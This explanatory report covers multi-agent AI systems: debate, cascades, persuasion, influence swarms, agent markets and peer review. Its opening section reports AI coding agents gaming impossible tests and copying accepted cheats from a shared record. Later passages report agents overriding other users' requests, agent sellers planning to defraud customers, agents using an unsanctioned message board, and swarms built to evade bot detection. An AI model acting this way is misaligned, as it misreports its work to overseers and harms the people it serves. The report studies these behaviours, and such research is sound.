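A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so imitation was not the only cause. Vaid traced the first-round cheating to a sentence in the agents' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

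Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the record cheated too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission and learn from the code how to pass an impossible test. If so, removing rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them as rejected, but Vaid has not tested this.

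Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because honest agents posted warnings in some networks but not others, and one programming problem produced no cheating. Shared channels can also appear without anyone planning them, as when OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

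Communication also limited the cheating. On the problem where cheating spread, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% were if the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The timing of warnings mattered too. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

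The results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no developer's models reliably avoid copying cheats. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but this difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes (39% against 32%).

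### When discussion beats a vote

Many developers have agents debate, hoping they will correct one another. In the usual form, described in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. A majority vote decides the result. The alternative is to skip the debate and vote on the first answers, which uses less computation.

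*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories of debate between agents. Hu and colleagues theorize that debate can outperform voting under certain conditions, while Choi and colleagues theorize that it leaves agents' average accuracy unchanged.

A simple case of the second theory shows how talking can erase a group's advantage over a single agent. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. If they keep copying randomly chosen members until everyone agrees, each agent's first answer is equally likely to win, so the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as one agent.

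Debate can do better if right answers are easier to recognise than wrong ones. An agent can check a correction to its arithmetic by redoing the sum, but it may have no way to check a different date for a battle. Hussain and Nielbo found evidence of this using MMLU subjects. In subjects where models could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning step by step before answering made them better at resisting wrong peers (by 7.2 points) and accepting right ones (by 9.6). In subjects that depended on recall, it made no clear difference to either.

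Debates among AI agents have had mixed results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that debates among copies of one model often fail to beat voting with the same computing budget. Debate seems to work better when agents disagree. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a debate method that relayed a deliberately diverse selection of messages beat a majority vote in eight of 12 comparisons. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), debates among different models scored 54.0% on GPQA, against 52.5% for a simple vote. That is a difference of three questions if the test was the common 198-question version.

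Larger gains are possible. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated in groups of three, and the majority was right 74.3% of the time. The minority was right in another 10% of cases, so a perfect method of identifying those cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

Using diverse models is not enough by itself to make a group of agents much more accurate. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) collected independent first answers and, where possible, reused them in differently organised groups. Mixing models and reasoning styles without any other structure raised accuracy by 0.5 points on school mathematics and 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Giving the most accurate agents more influence raised accuracy by 3.5 and 5.0 points respectively, while giving the least accurate agents more influence lowered it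 by 2.8 and 5.4 points. On GPQA, each of these arrangements changed accuracy by less than one point.

Agents gave more weight to high-status peers even when those peers' evidence was weak or wrong. To use status well, a designer therefore has to know which agents are reliable, which is easiest to establish on tasks where someone can score past answers.

### Why more links can make a group less accurate

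The number of links between agents affects how soon they agree and how often they are right. Suppose nine agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time and weighs it against the answers it can see, as in the earlier product example. The majority answer becomes the group's answer.

| Whose earlier answers an agent sees | Links | All nine agree | Majority is right |
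|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 36 | 58% | 84% |
| Those of its own team of three | 9 | 12% | 88% |
| Nobody's | 0 | 4% | 90% |

When all the agents are linked, an information cascade can spread through the whole group. If they work in three separate teams instead, a cascade in one team doesn't affect the other two, which can still outvote it. Someone who saw only the final answers might trust the fully linked group most, because it is so often unanimous.

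Some experiments show the same trade-off between fast agreement and accuracy. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a test in which seven agents dealt with misinformation. Denser networks agreed sooner but were more likely to settle confidently on a falsehood. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), denser networks also reached a convention faster for three of the four models tested.

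But links between agents can also help, especially if agents form their own answers before seeing anyone else's. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the accuracy of one set of GPT-3.5 groups rose from 70% to 75% when each agent could see six others instead of two. Studies of people have also had mixed results. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes one experiment in which social influence made people's estimates more alike but no more accurate, and another in which it improved estimates in networks without a central figure.

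Adding links between agents can prevent them from agreeing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert started networks of 100 agents with 80% answering yes and 20% answering no to a question about attitudes. The group always reached agreement when each agent saw only its nearest neighbours, but never when every agent saw all the others. This is probably because, on that type of question, agents switched from "no" to "yes" only when about 95% of the peers they saw disagreed with them. In the fully linked network, each "no" agent saw only about 81% disagree. In the sparser network, some "no" agents happened to have almost entirely "yes" neighbours, so they switched, which left other "no" agents with fewer neighbours who agreed with them.

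### An experiment to separate useful from harmful communication

Researchers could have agents answer many questions privately and then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would reconsider alone, with the same computing budget as the others. The second would see only their peers' answers, and the third would also see the reasons. In a random half of cases, the researchers would replace the peers' messages with equally polished arguments for a wrong answer. If communication is useful, agents should change their minds much more often when their peers are right than when their peers are wrong. If they switch about equally often either way, they are just copying.

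A test of debate among agents must compare its results with a vote on the agents' first answers. Suppose a single agent gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, a vote on five agents' private first answers gets 680 right, and the same five get 660 right after a debate. A researcher who compared the debate only with the single agent would report a gain of 60, although the debate lowered the group's score by 20.

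The experiment should also vary group size, test both groups of copies of one model and groups of different models, and include questions that agents can check for themselves and questions they can't. If reading peers' reasons helped only on checkable questions, an institution could let its agents discuss code and proofs freely, but it would do better to collect each agent's forecasts privately before any discussion.

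## How AI agents change what people believe

AI agents can change people's beliefs by arguing with them, by making an opinion look more common than it is, or by adding to the text that people and later language models learn from. The evidence is strongest for arguing, because researchers can randomly choose who talks to an AI. There is much less evidence for the other two.

### Persuasion in conversation

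In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a persuasive conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further, and AI moved them 12.9 points further. AI did better even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

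The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Much of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. The AI was also 41–52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, so a post in someone's feed is probably less persuasive than a conversation.

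These experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few would do otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, had people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

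| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

Hidden persuasion had few chances to work. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter the subject, but 40% never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. If the instruction had no effect on those people, it moved the rest by about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. The one-point shift in support is also uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7.

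A company could steer its chatbot less subtly. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues argue that an assistant that behaves like this risks detection and may lose users.

### Ten posts from one source

A network of accounts doesn't have to win an argument. It can make readers think that many people have separately reached the same conclusion.

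Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a factory has polluted the town's water. She then sees ten accounts say that it has. A person with independent information would say so 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so each independent post doubles the odds:

- ten independent sources: 1/9 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/9, or a probability of about 99%
- ten posts repeating one source: 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or a probability of about 18%

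If the source would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the posts provide no evidence for it and the probability should stay at 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes the same rule in logarithms, so that the evidence from each independent vote is added to the total, and describes a method for discounting votes that derive from other votes.

People often fail to discount agreement that traces back to a single source. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from a single source that others had repeated.

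Fake accounts can also do damage without convincing anyone, by giving people a good reason to distrust real agreement. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten accounts are repeating one source. Ten matching posts are much more likely if they are than if ten people had judged separately, so her confidence should rise only to about 20%, even if the ten really are independent.

### The warning about AI swarms

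In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents could fake agreement far better than earlier bots. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to how people respond. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so these agents can evade them by varying their wording and timing.

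Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the article, said in *AI swarms could fake public consensus, quietly distort democracy*, published by City St George's, that the article is about a shift from persuading people to manipulating what they think is normal. The experiment by Velez and colleagues tested persuasion through one assistant's arguments, so its results don't show how the appearance of a crowd affects what people believe.

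Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. In one of their examples, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI reduces. But cheaper posts will not necessarily reach the other 99% of users. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

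### Simulated populations

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a coordinated campaign in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They created 200 simulated people, each a language model with a profile based on a real Reddit user's past opinions. They added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority and ran 50 rounds of discussion.

| Topic | Position the agents argued for | Final support without agents | Final support with agents |
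|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The headline range of 12.5 to 33.2 points leaves out feminism, where the agents converted almost nobody. He and colleagues suggest that strong agreement protects a group from being swayed, but their figures don't clearly support this. Without the agents, 89.4% ended up in favour of capitalism, the largest majority, and 79.5% in favour of feminism, yet the agents shifted opinion most on capitalism.

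The simulation is more informative about which conditions matter. On abortion, five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and 80 agents had little effect if they posted only every eighth round. The 80 agents raised final opposition by one point if they left after ten rounds and by 5.5 points if they left after 30. Visibility also mattered, as a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% in a smaller group of 50.

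Simulations of people can show that a mechanism is possible and help researchers choose what to test, but they can't show how much real people would change their opinions. He and colleagues checked that the models reproduced users' past opinions reasonably well, which is different from checking that they respond to strangers' arguments as those users would. Language models often conform to the majority view among their peers, and unlike real users, they can't close the app or ask a friend.

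Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, built a more abstract model without language models. Each participant broadcasts messages, and the chance that another participant sees one is

chance of seeing a message = e^(−(a × distance + b × difference in belief − c × sender's influence))

The distance is the one between the two participants' positions in the network, and a, b and c set how much each term matters. If c is 1, one extra unit of influence makes a message about 2.7 times as likely to reach someone. Of the beliefs in the messages they see, participants tend to adopt those close to their own. The participants whose messages get the most views shape the next generation's messaging strategies.

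Bossens and colleagues gave the AI participants faster messaging, faster evolution and more influence over recommendations. The AIs then received 80–95% of all views. When they spread propaganda, they typically convinced half the humans of an extreme belief, and up to 85% when people drew their beliefs from only a few channels. These figures depend on advantages the researchers chose to give the AIs, so they don't predict what will happen on real platforms. Propaganda worked less well when people drew on more sources, and that result is more likely to apply elsewhere.

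### AI-run accounts in use

Documented influence campaigns have begun to resemble the swarms that researchers warned about. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) reported that state-backed groups in Iran and China, along with Israeli firms, had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and post from them with little human help. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, so no AI company could shut them down.

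*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) describes Iranian accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. One Israeli campaign used thousands of accounts to post both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. US officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude. Follower counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and some of the followers may have been fake.

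*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms, which are autonomous, from campaigns in which people use AI to run many accounts. OpenAI has mostly described campaigns run by people. In August 2026 it announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed expert institute. SC Magazine UK reported that some of the institute's listed experts had died before it existed, and that OpenAI judged the campaign's impact limited.

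The main obstacle to using AI to change what people believe has been distribution. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI could produce content but did not solve the problem of distributing it (Michigan Public, 2024). Agents that open accounts and build followings could make distribution easier.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network reserved for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and many people took the posts as evidence that machines were developing minds of their own.

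*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that people had written or prompted much of the content that attracted attention on Moltbook. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, which about 17,000 human accounts controlled, an average of 88 per account. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were steering the agents. The software woke each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular gaps suggested that a person had intervened. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An agent that posted every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, would score 0.25. Of the agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li considered autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li considered human-influenced.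 None of six viral events began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular timing is an imperfect clue that a human is directing an agent, because an agent left alone might also post irregularly if it posted only when something interested it. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular posters returned first. But every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the order of return may reflect only which owners were paying attention.

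Even an agent that posts regularly may be expressing its owner's views. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. Some owners give their agents more freedom than others. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, one owner wanted an agent "to take on a life of its own", while another considered using one as a brand ambassador.

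A few accounts also wrote much of the text on Moltbook. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the site intervened. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one author posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. The site is therefore poor evidence of what a large population of independent agents would come to believe, but better evidence that readers overestimate how many separate voices they are hearing.

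### The shared stock of text

Text posted online can influence people who never see it if language models are trained on it. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which an operator fills the web with claims so that models will absorb them in training. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently to reach the programs that collect training data. This doesn't show how much any model learned from the articles. Developers can remove copied articles before training, but this becomes harder if agents rewrite each copy.

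AI can also change the text people read without anyone intending propaganda. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates what happens when language models edit people's posts and slightly alter the opinions in them. In an invented example, each person's opinion is 20% their own starting view and 80% the average of the posts they read. If an editing tool shifts every post by one point on a 100-point scale, average opinion eventually moves by four points, because people respond to the shifted posts and the tool then shifts their replies too. If only half of the people use the tool, average opinion moves by two points.

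Han and colleagues describe a similar loop between people and models. Models learn from human writing and influence what people write next, and that new writing then becomes training data. People may also put less effort into writing, so later models would have less good material to learn from.

### Corrections, notes and deliberation

Persuasion by AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. These corrections may last longer than shifts in policy views because they give people specific facts they can remember and check.

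AI persuasion does not reliably lead people to true beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The social network X shows a proposed fact-check note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI write notes while leaving the ratings to people. In a 2024 experiment by Soham De and colleagues, a language model combined several existing notes into a new one, and people preferred the new note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. Another study, by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, found that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% once a human-written note appeared, though a note does little for anyone who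 saw the post before the note was added. AI could write notes sooner and cover more posts, but it could also propose more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

AI can help people who disagree find a shared position. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI system read participants' opinions, drafted a group statement and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, and a group can agree on something false. If thousands of groups used the same mediator, any slant in its drafts would affect them all.

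Schroeder and colleagues doubt that helpful swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms reward outrage and honest groups can't impersonate people. This is a good argument against using fake crowds to counter other fake crowds, but it applies less to fact-check notes and openly labelled mediators, which don't need to deceive anyone.

### Attention and reach

Influence does not grow in proportion to the amount of text produced, because people have limited time and trust some sources more than others. On Moltbook, more than 93% of comments received no reply. A campaign that doubles its output may mostly show more posts to the same few followers.

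A company with a popular assistant could have more influence than someone with thousands of little-read fake accounts, because it reaches more people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved support by 21 points. As a rough calculation, if 1% of voters had such a conversation, support across the electorate would move by 0.21 points at first, and by about 0.03 points ten months later if the effect faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If half of voters used a chatbot whose hidden persuasion moved each of them by one point, overall support would move by 0.5 points.

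Social platforms could measure the effect of fake accounts directly. After finding a network of them, a platform could hide the network's posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them, then survey both halves some weeks later. The survey should ask what people believe and how common they think each view is. If the two halves differed only in how common they thought a view was, the network would have made that view seem more popular without yet persuading anyone. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in a yes-or-no answer would take about 39,000 people in each half, which is feasible for a large platform but not for most university studies. Leaving known propaganda visible for weeks is hard to justify, so the platform might instead remove it for all users over a few days, in a random order, which would be safer but reveal less about lasting effects.

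A smaller experiment could avoid this problem by using harmless topics. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes networks of 25 positions, filled by people, AI or a mixture. Participants see their neighbours' statements, without knowing which neighbours are AI, and then revise their own. Researchers could vary how many of the AI participants repeat claims from one source and see whether people give those claims less weight. To study the effect on training data, a developer could train two small models on the same text, but leave a known propaganda network's pages out of one model's data, and compare their answers.

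## How AI agents acting for people change commerce and science

If agents that buy and sell for people have too little information about them, a market can run smoothly and still give people things they don't want. Experiments with real people and real goods have begun to measure this problem. Science has a similar problem when AI helps researchers write papers faster than anyone can check them. Most of the evidence in science so far concerns researchers who use AI tools, not agents that do research alone.

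### What agents know about their users

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a small market for books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each person's agent then traded on an open floor for a book that person would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic compare the agents' judgments with those rankings.

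For any two of the ten books, the agent and its user preferred the same one in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it would still allow many bad trades. Suppose two people might swap books, each is equally likely to prefer either book, and each has an agent that is right 61% of the time. However well the agents haggle, 37% of the swaps they both approve would leave both people better off (0.61 × 0.61), 48% would help one and hurt the other, and 15% would leave both with a book they like less.

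According to Chen and colleagues, the 201 participants across the whole market ended with an average score of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. If the losses from imprecise representation and imperfect trading simply add up, representing preferences perfectly would have raised the score to about 0.84, while perfect trading would have raised it only to about 0.60. Lower transaction costs are therefore worth much less when an agent represents its user's preferences poorly. Still, 0.89 is a demanding standard, and someone deciding whether to use an agent would want to know how well she would do by herself in the time she was willing to spend.

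Hadfield and Koh note that mistakes of this kind can cancel out across a market. The mistakes don't cancel out if agents all fill gaps in their information with the same guess about what a typical reader likes. The overall score in Project Swap doesn't show whether the agents made the same guess.

People can help their agents choose better by telling them more, but Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can use these descriptions to work out how much a buyer would be willing to pay. For example, a parent might tell her agent that she needs a pushchair by Friday and cares more about safety than price. If the agent repeats this to a shop, the shop has no reason to offer her a discount.

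### Stronger and weaker agents

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), tested what happens when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and let agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the runs, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees actually exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

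The same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when the AI model Opus represented the seller and for $38 when the model Haiku did. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. In runs where some people had Opus and others had Haiku, those with Opus completed about two more deals each.

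The extra $27 came from the models that negotiated the sale, not from any difference in the bicycle. If such gaps became common, recent prices for used bicycles would partly reflect which models had negotiated the sales, so they would be a less reliable guide to what a bicycle was worth.

Participants showed little sign of noticing the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average near the middle doesn't prove that people found every deal fair, because deals unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a result at least that favourable to Opus would still occur about one time in six, so the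 sample is too small to show whether they could tell the difference.

Instructions did little to make up for a weaker model. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell more often or pay less. They sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic controlled for this, their instructions had no clear effect. When Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A user who can't afford a strong model may therefore be unable to get equally good deals by giving a weak one careful instructions.

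Markets can reduce the advantage by leaving less to negotiate. Chen and colleagues note that eBay moved from auctions to posted prices, and that some school districts adopted assignment methods partly to protect honest families from more strategic ones. Posted prices would not remove all of the advantage, since someone still has to choose the price. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several people bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35. If both had sold at their asking prices, the gap would have been $20 instead of $30.

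General-purpose models may also bargain against programs built for the task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and statistical agents built for bargaining in the same games. People and language models made similar total gains, though the models traded more conservatively. The statistical agents gained the most. They made aggressive proposals, which the other side often rejected.

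### Choosing among offers and sharing with others

Agents can also fail to benefit from having more choices. In one simulated marketplace, all the models favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. The models came close to the best possible result only under ideal search conditions, and they did much worse as the market grew. In the earlier roofing example, the cheapest of 62 quotes averaged about $8,060. An agent that collected all 62 but accepted the first would pay $10,000 on average, and builders would learn to answer faster instead of charging less. A marketplace could remove that incentive by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order.

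Problems also arise when people share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four everyday settings of this kind with simulated users. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

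Different simple rules helped in different settings. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results. For group orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering worked better. Using a single agent for everyone avoids much of this trouble, but everyone must then trust that agent with their preferences and any conflict between them.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

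A driver who knows nothing about cars can't tell whether hers needed a new gearbox, even after the garage has fitted one. Economists call goods and services like this credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play both the sellers and the customers in such a market.

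Four customers each have a big problem or a small one, with equal probability. They don't know which they have, but the four sellers do. If the problems are car trouble, a major repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a minor repair costs 2 and fixes only a small one. A working car is worth 10 to the customer, and she receives 1.6 if she stays away. With no rules, a seller earns most by doing the minor repair and charging for the major one. A customer who expects this has an even chance of getting a working car, so her average gain from a visit is 5 minus the price of a major repair. Since prices are whole numbers, she should visit a seller only if that price is 3 or less.

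In one-round markets, sellers with no stated objective charged about 5 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one, and always planned to cheat. Customers could expect to lose 3, and none took part. When a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem, every customer took part.

A weaker rule required sellers to charge for the repair they actually did. Sellers with no stated objective now charged 4 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one. They earned 2 on the minor repair and only 1 on the major one, so they had a reason to do the minor repair every time. Customers could then expect to gain only 1, less than the 1.6 they would get by staying away, but they all came. Sellers told to maximise their own profit charged 5 and 9, which earned them 3 on either repair and gave them no reason to cheat, yet no customers came. Staying away was sensible because these sellers often planned to cheat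 anyway, but the customers seem to have responded to how high the prices were and not to the incentives behind them.

When the same agents played 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, yet cheating remained common. The table gives the total income of sellers and customers over the 16 rounds. If every customer had received an honest repair, the total would have been 384.

| Safeguard | Sellers told to maximise their own profit | Sellers with no stated objective |
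|---|---|---|
| None | 244 | 234 |
| Customers can recognise sellers | 155 | 322 |
| Sellers must charge for the repair they did | 158 | 129 |
| Both | 201 | 242 |

Letting customers recognise sellers raised income in one column and lowered it in the other. With profit-maximising sellers, customers kept returning to sellers who lost them money, as long as the price was low. The charging rule on its own lowered income in both columns, because sellers raised their prices and kept doing the wrong repair.

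Erlei and Meub compared these markets with a 2011 experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. More customers took part in the agents' markets and prices were lower, but a few sellers got much more of the business. Reputation and the charging rule helped people more reliably than they helped agents. Fraud was more polarised among agents, which cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on their instructions. Part of this follows from the design, since all four sellers in a market were copies of one model with the same objective, while four people would differ. The study also used only one model.

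Telling sellers to care about customers nearly eliminated the most harmful fraud, giving a customer with a big problem only a minor repair, but businesses might not give such instructions. Sellers told to maximise the combined income of both sides charged so little that they lost money. Sellers told to care about fairness did better, and under the charging rule they earned more than sellers with any other objective. A business might therefore choose a fair agent out of self-interest, although the experiment did not test whether a single cheat could do well among fair competitors.

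Smarter buyers won't necessarily fix such markets. Chen and colleagues point to George Akerlof's 1970 argument that a market can collapse because buyers reason correctly. In a simple version, the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer who can't judge its quality. If the buyer offers $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to her, so she loses $1,500 on average. She would lose money at any other price too, since she gets at most 75 cents of value, on average, for each dollar she pays. An agent that works this out protects its user by buying nothing, even though every car would be worth more to her than to its owner. Buyers in such a market need better evidence about the cars, for example from independent inspections.

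### More papers to check

Scientific papers resemble credence goods in that most readers can't repeat the experiments, so they rely on the authors' honesty and on peer review. Törnberg argues that this system worked partly because papers took a long time to produce, which limited how much reviewers had to read.

AI appears to be loosening that limit. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that researchers who began drafting papers with language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background, though some may have started using AI because they already had more to write up. Complex prose was previously associated with better papers, but in papers written with AI it was associated with weaker ones. Editors have therefore lost good writing as a quick sign of careful work, much as employers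 lost a useful signal in tailored job applications.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers and found that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics across science and 22% less engagement between scientists. A likely explanation is that AI draws scientists to questions with plenty of data. The analysis goes back decades and includes older methods such as image recognition, so it provides little evidence about agents that write papers. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who wrote with language models cited a wider range of earlier work, which suggests that AI need not narrow science in every way.

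The pressure on reviewers is most visible in AI research. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 11,600 papers for its 2025 meeting and more than 19,000 for 2026. The field was already growing quickly, so AI writing tools can't explain the whole increase. Reviewers have responded by using AI too. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had substantially changed or written 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. For ICLR 2026, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. The two figures measure different things, and detectors make mistakes, but both suggest that models judged many papers whose authors expected a human reviewer.

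### How checking falls behind

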